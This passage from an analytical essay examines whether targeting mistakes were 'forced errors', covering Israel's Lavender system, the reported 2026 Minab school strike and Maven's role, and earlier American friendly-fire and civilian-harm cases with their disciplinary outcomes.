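According to a +972 passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that humans often served as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that Lavender was right about only 90% of the people it identified as militants. Fortune said it could not verify the accounts of +972's unnamed sources.

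At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take about 206 hours to review (37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600). The total rises quickly with a longer check:

| Time per name | Total hours | Officers needed to finish in 30 eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 617 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 26 |

If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. At ten minutes a name, officers would have spent about 100 minutes for each wrong name they found, assuming the check caught them all. Twenty-six officers is not many for an army at war, although officers who can judge this kind of intelligence may be scarce. The longer check therefore looks feasible for the army, but not for a single officer ordered to clear hundreds of names in a shift, who could check only 48 in eight hours.

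The calculation does not show that officers spent 206 hours on the list, or that 3,700 civilians died. The 20-second figure is one person's account of their own habit, and others may have taken longer. The list reportedly held 37,000 names at its peak, but officers may not have reviewed every name or attacked every person on it. The error rate depends on who counts as a militant, which is hard to decide when someone has only a loose connection to Hamas.

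The 10% figure makes sense only as the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. If it were the chance of wrongly marking any given civilian, Lavender would have listed about 200,000 civilians in a territory of roughly two million people, far more than the whole list. The share is also more useful to an approving officer, because it means that about one in ten names on the screen was a mistake.

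The content of the check matters more than its length. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it can't distinguish a male militant from a male civil defence worker. Most of the people marked by mistake were probably men, so most would have passed. Spending ten minutes on the same check would not have caught more of these errors, though an officer with the right records might have needed only one minute to catch them.

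Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny Lavender's existence in its response. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military maintains that the software's data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. That claim could be true even if every detail in Abraham's article is right. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves it has made the decision. The dispute is over whether that officer had any real chance of noticing a mistake.

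The first part of the definition requires that the system make errors much more likely. Whether Lavender did so is unknown, because nobody has published an error rate for the lists that Israeli analysts drew up without it. If those analysts also got one name in ten wrong, Lavender did not make any single approval more likely to be wrong. It would still have led to many more mistakes by making the list longer, since a 10% error rate produces 100 wrong names in a list of 1,000 and 3,700 in a list of 37,000.

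The evidence on foreseeability is stronger. If intelligence officials knew the error rate and the army still did not require a serious check, the army could predict that officers would approve wrong names, in much the same way as the commander in the bakery case.

It is unclear whether the officers could have avoided the errors. The army did not require a check, but that does not mean it forbade one. As in the bakery case, the answer depends on whether the officers could access the raw intelligence and how hard their superiors were pressing for more targets. Shereshevsky's experiments suggest that Israeli personnel do not automatically defer to software, but his participants did not have thousands of names to get through.

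### How a school stayed on a target list

The American case concerns a single building, so the mistake can be traced from one stage to the next. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

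The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike, but the evidence against it is strong. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) points out that the missile was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war fires. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A Bloomberg investigation, cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), reported that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

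Bloomberg published that investigation in September 2026, using accounts from officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the mistake began. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed the location as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images had shown signs of civilian use for years: walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound, a playground, and sports markings.

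At least some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main database used for targeting. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times had reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information with one another.

The armed forces therefore had both correct and outdated information, and the people choosing targets used the outdated information. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists old satellite images among the causes that investigators identified. A person who compared an old image with an old record would have found that they agreed, and might reasonably have taken this as confirmation. This check has the same weakness as having a second officer check a target on the same misleading screen.

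Other early accounts fit this one, though they differ in detail. In March the Washington Post reported that officials had taken the building for an arms depot. A person familiar with the strike told the paper that "initially there was some confusion on why it was on the target list" (carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Israeli officials said nobody had discussed or cross-checked the target with their forces. An arms depot could well have been part of the old compound, but the confusion suggests that the reason for listing the building was not obvious even to people who knew about the strike.

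The most damaging account came from CNN in July. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that senior military officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said senior commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development software.

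If this is right, the armed forces had a working safeguard and commanders overrode it. But the warnings seem to have covered the age of the intelligence in general, and no one has reported a warning that identified this particular building as a school. When hundreds of targets carry the same alert, a busy commander has less reason to worry about any one of them and can easily treat the alert as a formality. That makes the commanders' decision easier to understand but hardly excuses it, since they could have had the records checked without knowing which ones were wrong.

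### What Maven contributed

The American armed forces plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, software now supplied by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces and from which Google withdrew in 2018 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). It also helped to choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

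Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school site, among others, for attack on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to the same sources, some people at Central Command placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and the system had cut the work of drawing up target lists from hours to minutes.

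Maven seems to have passed on a mistake that was already in the database. The site was listed as an IRGC facility, so software that relied on the database would recommend it. But the recommendation may have made the mistake harder to see. An analyst who opens an old record can notice its date, while an item on a freshly generated list looks new even if its information is ten years old. Nobody has tested whether Maven's display had this effect on analysts, although it would explain why they trusted Maven too much.

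Published figures on Maven's accuracy do not settle the matter, because they are old and concern a different task. According to Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites from a 2024 Bloomberg article, the system could correctly identify objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but the description attached to it was wrong. Software that recognised every truck and launcher would not have corrected that description unless someone had also set it to look for playgrounds.

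The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is also disputed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account links Claude to the choice of the school as a target.

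Speed matters more to the question of forced error than either system's accuracy. Cooper has said that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, counts 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. An armed force can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Comparing a current satellite image with the record for each of 1,000 first-day targets, at ten minutes per target, would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Even if each check had taken an hour, 125 analysts could have finished in one shift, and the United States had much longer than that to prepare, because it and Israel chose when the war would start.

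Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes software that can compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a review for Minab. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed the new walls and entrance. But without comparing old and current images, reviewers "would have had little reason to doubt" that the area was military.

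### The missing civilian-harm specialists

The American armed forces also employ specialists who assess the danger to civilians around a proposed target and might have caught the mistake. EconoTimes, summarising Bloomberg, reports that these specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts and partly because of decisions that changed their role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly partisan newsletter, calls the office responsible for protecting civilians "gutted".

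The cuts matter to this case because they were made at the blunt end, where neither analysts nor approving officers had any say. They also removed the civilian-harm specialists. A targeting analyst looks for evidence that a building is military, whereas a civilian-harm specialist would look for evidence that people live, work or study there, and would have looked first for something like the playground.

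It is less certain that a full team would have saved the school. If the specialists had examined 200 of the 1,000 first-day targets, chosen at random, they would have had a 20% chance of checking the school. A sensible team would start with the riskiest sites, but nothing in the database marked the school as one. To estimate how much the cuts contributed, investigators would need information that isn't public: how many targets the team used to review before a campaign, how it chose them, and how often it found a civilian building labeled as military.

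### The death toll and the UN mission

Counts of the dead differ by up to about 15, depending on who compiled them:

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev's account | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| UN communication of July 2026 | At least 168 | No separate figure |
| Klare | Over 170 | "Mostly students" |

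Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead, with at least 95 wounded, and includes an adjacent pharmacy in the area hit. Its figure and the UN mission's are probably the most reliable because Airwars recorded victims' names and ages, which others can check, though such a list can miss victims nobody could identify. Some coverage gives a figure of 178, but that covers two American strikes that day, this one and another on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

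The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its findings on 17 September. It rejected the possibility that the school had been hit by accident during an attack on the neighbouring military site. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's.

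News reports disagree about which crime the mission found. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes it as finding an "indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes it as finding the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's view that American forces acted recklessly before the strike. The mission may have found more than one crime, but the difference matters because someone who honestly believed the school was an IRGC facility did not intentionally attack a civilian object, though they may still have attacked one recklessly.

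Anzalone also writes that, according to the mission, the United States "intentionally targeted" the building. The mission's rejection of an accident rules out a stray missile, but it is compatible with Bloomberg's account of an outdated record. A crew that fires at a building because a database wrongly lists it as a military facility still intends to hit that building.

Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. It therefore had to judge American conduct without an American account of what the people who approved the strike had seen. This is a serious gap in a finding of recklessness, though the United States could have filled it. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued more narrowly in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument needs less evidence about anyone's state of mind, because the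 signs of a school were visible from above and the attack did not have to happen that morning.

### Was it the software, the process or a person?

Some accounts present AI as a cause of the strike, and others as a distraction from the real causes. According to Bloomberg, reliance on Maven contributed to the strike, along with the old record, the old images and the staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, goes further. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

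Officials who spoke to the New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed humans rather than AI. These people had less information than Bloomberg's sources had by September, after months of investigation. All the sources were anonymous, and any of them could have had an interest in the answer, since people responsible for the database might prefer to blame the software, or vice versa.

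*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that the fault for the Minab strike lies in how the Pentagon makes targeting decisions, rather than with either a human or a machine. Crootof calls the strike another preventable tragedy, "with an AI twist", and compares it with two American strikes in Afghanistan. The 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified people killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake".

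Her comparison is good evidence that an armed force can make such mistakes without Maven, but it does not show that Maven made no difference at Minab. Tiredness may cause a driver to crash even though drivers who are wide awake also crash. Comparing how often American strikes hit the wrong target before and after Maven was introduced would help show whether it raised the risk.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) attempted something like this for early military AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm, and its headline finding is that harm increased when AI was introduced. This challenges the assumption that the software makes strikes safer, but it is weak evidence that the software caused the increase. Harm could also have risen because the United States carried out more strikes or chose riskier targets. The study also concerns an early version of Maven, used in a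 much smaller campaign.

On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting at Minab but that a human had made the final decision, which EconoTimes notes was his own assessment. He is very likely right, since Cooper has also said that a human always makes the final decision about what to strike. But his assessment is compatible with both Bloomberg's account and Crootof's, and it doesn't establish what the person who approved the strike could see or how long they had to decide.

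Crootof's view is the most convincing of these, with one amendment. The reported failures at Minab were mostly decisions about process: who updates the database, who must look at a recent image, who may override an alert, and how many specialists to employ. But the process also includes how an armed force uses its software. A commander who knows a list takes minutes to produce will expect it sooner than one who knows it takes a day, and analysts have to meet that expectation. Maven can therefore contribute to errors even when its output is correct.

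### The unreleased report and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. This is awkward because Central Command ran the campaign and some of the reported failures are its own.

On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three months later Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a release date by 26 October. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials intended to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. There was no sign of a published report in November's news.

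The main accounts of the Pentagon's review mention no disciplinary action over Minab. That is weak evidence that there was none, since an armed force can reprimand people privately. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Pentagon has treated the strike as one person's failure, several people's, or nobody's.

In the meantime, Central Command has worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more publicly available information about civilian activity near a target. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises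 a strike.

These changes are aimed at the right problem. A repair made after an accident does not prove that its designers should have thought of it earlier, but these ideas were not obscure, since the alerts CNN described already told commanders to recheck old intelligence. The armed forces also made the changes within seven months, while fighting a war, so cost and difficulty are poor explanations for not making them sooner.

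Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst dismisses a flag, or no flag appears, the old label remains for the next target list. The new checks could also lead analysts to trust Maven more, because they may take the absence of a warning to mean that the building has been checked. That would be reasonable only if Maven rarely missed a school, and neither Central Command nor Palantir has published the miss rate.

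### Whose errors were forced

Several people made mistakes before the missiles reached Minab, and the three parts of the definition give different results for each of them. The table also includes the Israeli officers who used Lavender:

| Person and error | System made it much more likely | Those in control could have foreseen it | Person had little chance to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli officer approves a wrong name | Unknown, with nothing to compare | Yes, if the army knew the error rate | Unknown |
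| Central Command analyst accepts the school as a target | Probably, because of the old record | Yes, if the reports of warnings are right | Unclear |
| Senior American commander sets aside the warnings | Not shown | Not shown | No, if CNN's sources are right |
| American official approves the strike | Probably, because of the old record | Yes, if the reports of warnings are right | Unknown |

The old record almost certainly made the strike more likely, since it is hard to imagine an analyst proposing, or an official approving, a strike on a building listed in the database as a primary school. This is a judgement about cause, not a measured effect, but it is safer than any about the Vincennes's displays. Maven's separate effect is much less certain. People drawing up a target list by hand could have included the school because of the same record, and they might or might not have noticed how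 old the record was.

The error was foreseeable if people in charge could have predicted that some old records would be wrong and that analysts working quickly would accept them, even if no one could have predicted an attack on this school. The reported alerts are evidence that someone had predicted both problems and designed a warning for them.

The senior commanders have the weakest claim to a forced error, because they reportedly had the warning and the authority to act on it. They were under pressure to have the lists ready, but the school was a fixed building that would still have been there a week later. Removing every target with old intelligence from the first day's list might have given Iran time to move weapons or people from some of them, but a commander could have kept the urgent targets while someone checked the rest. Two anonymous sources used the word "expediency", which suggests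 that the commanders did not separate urgent targets from the others, but the commanders have not given their side.

How much the analysts were to blame depends largely on what Maven displayed. If it showed the date of the intelligence and offered a recent image, an analyst who ignored both was careless or showed the automation bias that experiments find in busy people. If it showed only a label and a location, and the analyst had a few minutes for a long list, most competent analysts would probably have accepted the school as a target too. The Pentagon could test this by giving similar analysts the same list, with a few civilian buildings under old military labels, and counting how many of those buildings they found when working at different speeds.

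Petraeus had in mind the official who approved the strike, the person about whom least is known. That official may have been one of the commanders who received the warnings, in which case the error was avoidable. But if someone more senior received the warnings and did not pass them on, and the official was given a target that analysts had apparently vetted, with an IRGC label and no sign of the record's age, approving it was probably a forced error.

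## Who was blamed and punished

If armed forces distinguish forced errors from careless ones, their disciplinary records should show that operators who had little chance to avoid a mistake went unpunished, and that the people who set the conditions were held accountable for those conditions. Outsiders cannot yet check this for Minab, but several older American cases are closed, and the military has published at least part of its decisions.

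American commanders have three main ways to punish a mistake. The first is a court-martial, which is a criminal trial. The second is Article 15 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which lets a commander decide guilt without a trial and impose a limited penalty, such as a loss of pay, unless the accused demands a court-martial. The third is administrative action, which includes removal from a post and letters of counselling, admonition or reprimand. These letters are not convictions, but a reprimand, the most severe of them, can end a career.

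### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft, was supposed to tell the pilots who else was flying there. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the AWACS crew knew about the helicopters but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts, but nobody told them friendly helicopters were in the area.

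The pilots also queried the helicopters electronically and reported no lasting friendly reply. Investigators never fully explained why. Each pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot saw them for three or four seconds and took them for Iraqi Hinds. When he asked his wingman to confirm this, the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he had seen two helicopters.

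An Air Force board blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the pilots. Another government inquiry counted 130 human errors, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

The military investigated 14 officers. Only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the controllers on the AWACS, went to trial, and the court acquitted him of dereliction of duty. Another officer on the AWACS received a reprimand under Article 15. The Air Force charged the wingman with dereliction and negligent homicide but dropped the charges. It never charged the lead pilot, who had misidentified the helicopters and fired first. Both pilots received administrative reprimands. GAO itemises eight administrative letters in all but gives the total as nine in its summary.

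The pilots' ignorance of the helicopters was largely forced on them, but they did not have to rush. Task force officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the fighters had time to leave, refuel and return. The wingman admitted that they should have made another pass. Officials also described an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later.

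The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide because he considered the pilots' misidentification an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". This is hard to accept, since armed pilots who don't know about friendly helicopters are more likely to mistake them for enemies, and preventing such mistakes was part of the AWACS crew's job. If every error by the last person in the chain counts as unforeseeable, nobody earlier in the chain can be responsible for inducing it.

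The two groups of officers also had different investigators. The team examining the AWACS crew took new testimony and flew on an AWACS. The commander of the pilots' own wing examined the pilots, relying on the accident board's report without interviewing anyone. That report omitted the pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to a senior officer on the AWACS, who could have stopped the attack. GAO thought a fuller report could have influenced the later discipline.

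In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff wrote critical evaluations of seven officers. Two were brigadier generals, one of whom had been a colonel at the time of the shootdown. He also barred the two pilots from flying for three years and barred three AWACS officers, including Wang, from controlling aircraft for at least three years. He said earlier performance reports had failed to reflect the officers' shortcomings, but the timing suggests pressure from Congress contributed to his decisions.

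Within a day of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the fighters' daily orders, which suggests that the task force could easily have taken this precaution earlier.

### The Tarnak Farm bombing, 2002

On 17 April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an F-16 pilot in the Illinois Air National Guard, saw gunfire near Kandahar in Afghanistan, declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb. It hit Canadian soldiers training on the Tarnak Farm range, killing four and injuring eight.

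The Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry found that the soldiers had done nothing wrong and that their weapons could not have threatened the aircraft at the height they were flying. It held the two F-16 pilots primarily at fault, but also found that neither knew about the exercise. According to CBS News' *Reprimand, Fine For Fighter Pilot*, Schmidt told investigators in his defence that his superiors had never warned him about the exercise.

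Mistaking the gunfire for an attack may therefore have been a forced error, but dropping the bomb was not. Schmidt's flight leader, Major William Umbach, had warned him to make sure the people below were not friendly, and an AWACS controller had told him to "stand by" and then to "hold fire". Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who decided the case, wrote that a pilot who felt threatened should have moved to a safe distance and waited. Schmidt could have done this even if he was certain the gunfire came from the enemy.

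Both pilots initially faced charges of involuntary manslaughter, assault and dereliction of duty. The preliminary hearing officer found enough evidence for a trial but recommended lesser measures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire hearing officer recommends against courts-martial*. Umbach received a reprimand, and Carlson supported his request to retire. Schmidt refused an Article 15 hearing in 2003, so Carlson sent him to court-martial for dereliction alone. A year later, Schmidt accepted the hearing.

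Carlson found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty and described his conduct as "willful misconduct". He reprimanded Schmidt and took $5,672 of his pay, the most that Article 15 allowed. Schmidt could no longer fly Air Force aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. Another general rejected his appeal in August 2004.

The order to hold fire justifies punishing Schmidt. But someone was also responsible for telling the pilots about the exercise, and the Air Force charged no one above them. The Canadian board wrote that there were "a number of reasons" the pilots did not know about it. In the published version of the board's report, the findings on coordination between ground and air forces are blank.

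### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

The gunship that attacked the Kunduz hospital on 3 October 2015 took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, before its crew had received all the usual information. Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016) reports that the crew then had to evade a missile, and that the targeting system directed them to an open field. They searched by eye for a building that matched the description of their target and chose the hospital, about 400 metres from the correct building.

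Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list but did not compare the coordinates, as Opinio Juris points out. The crew watched the building for 68 minutes, then fired 211 rounds over about half an hour, killing 42 people. Hospital staff alerted American officials 11 minutes after the firing began, but it continued for another 19 minutes.

US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) attributed the attack to human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but did not find that they had committed a war crime, because none of them knew the building was a hospital. Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness would have been enough to make the attack a war crime.

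Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative measures over the US airstrike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan, and nobody faced criminal charges. Mic's *US Airstrike on Afghan Doctors Without Borders Hospital Ruled Mistake*, citing the Los Angeles Times, lists one suspension and removal from command, seven reprimands, six cases of counselling and two of retraining. Stars and Stripes reports that the general was the person removed from command, but CENTCOM does not identify that person.

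According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, senior commanders limited the punishment to administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and because of mitigating factors such as the equipment failures. But the published explanation covers all 16 people together. The faulty targeting system helps to excuse the crew for looking in the wrong place, but not the headquarters staff who had both the coordinates and the no-strike list.

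Even the crew had only a partial excuse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels* reports that investigators judged it unreasonable for the commanders on the ground and in the aircraft to believe they had the right target. The crew also had 68 minutes, far longer than the officer in the bakery case had.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops, a US drone strike killed the aid worker Zemerai Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Over about eight hours, a team in Qatar had come to believe that his car was carrying explosives. The team treated ordinary actions, such as loading a package carefully or stopping at a checkpoint, as evidence of a plot.

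Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people in a 45-day review of the strike that killed 10 civilians in Afghanistan. He attributed the error to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*). He called the strike "an honest mistake" and said the strike team's conclusions were "not unreasonable" given the information it had (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

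Said recommended no discipline but left the decision to commanders (Army Times, *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, 2021). In December the Pentagon announced that nobody would face punishment. Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's employer, had already asked how there could have been a mistake if "no one acted wrongly" (The Washington Times, 2021).

Said's findings do not establish that the error was forced, which would answer Kwon by clearing the people who made it of blame. He also concluded that officials had made their first assessments too quickly and with too little analysis, and the team itself had spent hours interpreting the information that supposedly made its conclusions reasonable. Even if the team deserved an excuse, the next step should have been to examine who had given it so few safeguards against its own assumptions. The Pentagon did not publicly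 hold anyone responsible for that either.

### Seven cases compared

After the Vincennes shootdown, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped the only proposed penalty, a letter of censure for an air-defence officer, and the Navy later gave Captain Rogers a medal for his service during that period. No one is publicly known to have been punished for the Patriot shootdowns.

After the McCain collision, Commander Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction, lost $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler also pleaded guilty and lost a rank. The Navy removed several senior officers, including the commander of the Seventh Fleet, after this collision and another that summer.

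| Case | Official finding | Main outcome | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain acted prudently | No penalty | Nobody |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Chain of errors from task force to pilots | One acquittal, and letters for most of the others | Two generals |
| Tarnak Farm, 2002 | Pilots at fault | Reprimands for both pilots, and a fine for one | The flight leader |
| Patriot, 2003 | False classification and false missile track contributed | No known penalty | Nobody known |
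| Kunduz, 2015 | Human error compounded by equipment failures | 16 administrative measures | One general |
| McCain, 2017 | Crew errors, made likelier by the design | Two guilty pleas | A fleet commander |
| Kabul, 2021 | Honest mistake | No penalty | Nobody |

The armed forces brought criminal charges in only three cases, the Black Hawk, Tarnak Farm and McCain accidents. In all three, most or all of the dead were American or allied personnel. Bias towards their own side could explain this, but so could the fact that these accidents happened outside a battle, when the people involved had more time. Seven cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

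The penalties also do not closely follow the three parts of the definition of a forced error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error that came close to being forced, so leniency towards them fits the definition. Schmidt's punishment fits it too. But the Vincennes's air-defence adviser, whose error was easy to avoid, received no penalty.

### Mistakes that kept recurring

A military can also treat each mistake as an isolated event. Hathaway and Khan looked for patterns in more than 1,300 American assessments of claims that airstrikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan obtained the records by suing the Department of Defense. The military judged just over 200 of the claims credible, meaning that civilian casualties were more likely than not, and rejected about 1,100.

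With a team of assistants, Hathaway and Khan read the credible assessments, discussed the recurring causes and compared some of the cases with public sources. They also drew on Khan's reporting for the New York Times from strike sites, where the causes and casualties often looked different:

| Feature of the strike | Military's credible cases | Sites Khan visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% | 17% |
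| Failure to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% |
| Children killed or injured | 27% | 62% |

The military relied heavily on video, and these records include only one site visit by its investigators, so it probably missed some of its own errors. But the sites Khan visited were not a random sample. Khan had to locate the impact and find witnesses, which may have been easier after strikes that killed more people, so the true gap could be smaller.

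The causes often resembled those at Minab. The intelligence for a 2017 strike on a supposed weapons factory in Tabqa, Syria, was 10 and 28 months old and described the building as a former bakery. The military rejected claims of casualties there for lack of evidence. In another case, a task force assumed that white bags at a compound held explosives ingredients, then misread the effects of its own strike on a truck as proof. Analysts later decided the site was probably a cotton gin.

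Pressure from above could distort casualty estimates before a strike. Planners expected no civilian deaths from the 2015 bombing of a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, but as many as 70 civilians died. The Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours reworking the plan to bring the casualty estimate low enough to make the strike "executable", and that this was standard practice. An officer who approved such a strike would have seen a low estimate without knowing how the staff had reached it.

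Hathaway and Khan conclude that the repeated errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn. The records support the claim that the errors were foreseeable, because the military's own staff kept documenting the same problems. The study did not compare these strikes with successful ones, so it cannot show how much any one practice raised the error rate. Hathaway and Khan know of no American service member who has been held criminally responsible for such mistakes.

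They observe that after Hawija, the planners could blame the commander's demands, and the commander could blame the planners' estimate. When everyone has a partial excuse, no one has to correct the cause, and the forced errors can continue.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone describes a different danger, in which one person takes too much of the blame. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators even though automation had limited what they could understand or control.

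Schmidt received most of the blame for Tarnak Farm, but his case is a weak example of a forced error because he could have obeyed the order to hold fire. The Kunduz crew shared the blame with ground forces and a general. Nobody received an official punishment after the Vincennes and Kabul attacks.

Wang is a closer fit. He was the only person tried over the Black Hawk shootdown, though he had neither misidentified the helicopters nor fired on them. But he was not powerless, because he supervised people who had information the pilots lacked. The court acquitted him. Butler may be the best example. He was responsible for training the McCain's crew on the steering system but had reportedly received very little training on it himself. However, the Navy also punished his captain and removed admirals.

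The idea predicts who escapes blame better than who receives it. No designer or procurement official was publicly punished in any of the seven cases. An armed force can also protect a badly designed system without blaming an operator, by calling the event an honest mistake and closing the matter. Official penalties are only a partial test, however, because a person can lose their reputation without receiving one.

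In *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Drake treats the Kunduz gunship as semi-autonomous and argues that responsibility becomes harder to assign as weapons become more autonomous. That may be true of future weapons, but Kunduz is weak evidence for it. The crew chose the hospital by eye after the targeting system failed, and the military readily identified 16 people whose conduct deserved review.

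### Whom people blame in experiments

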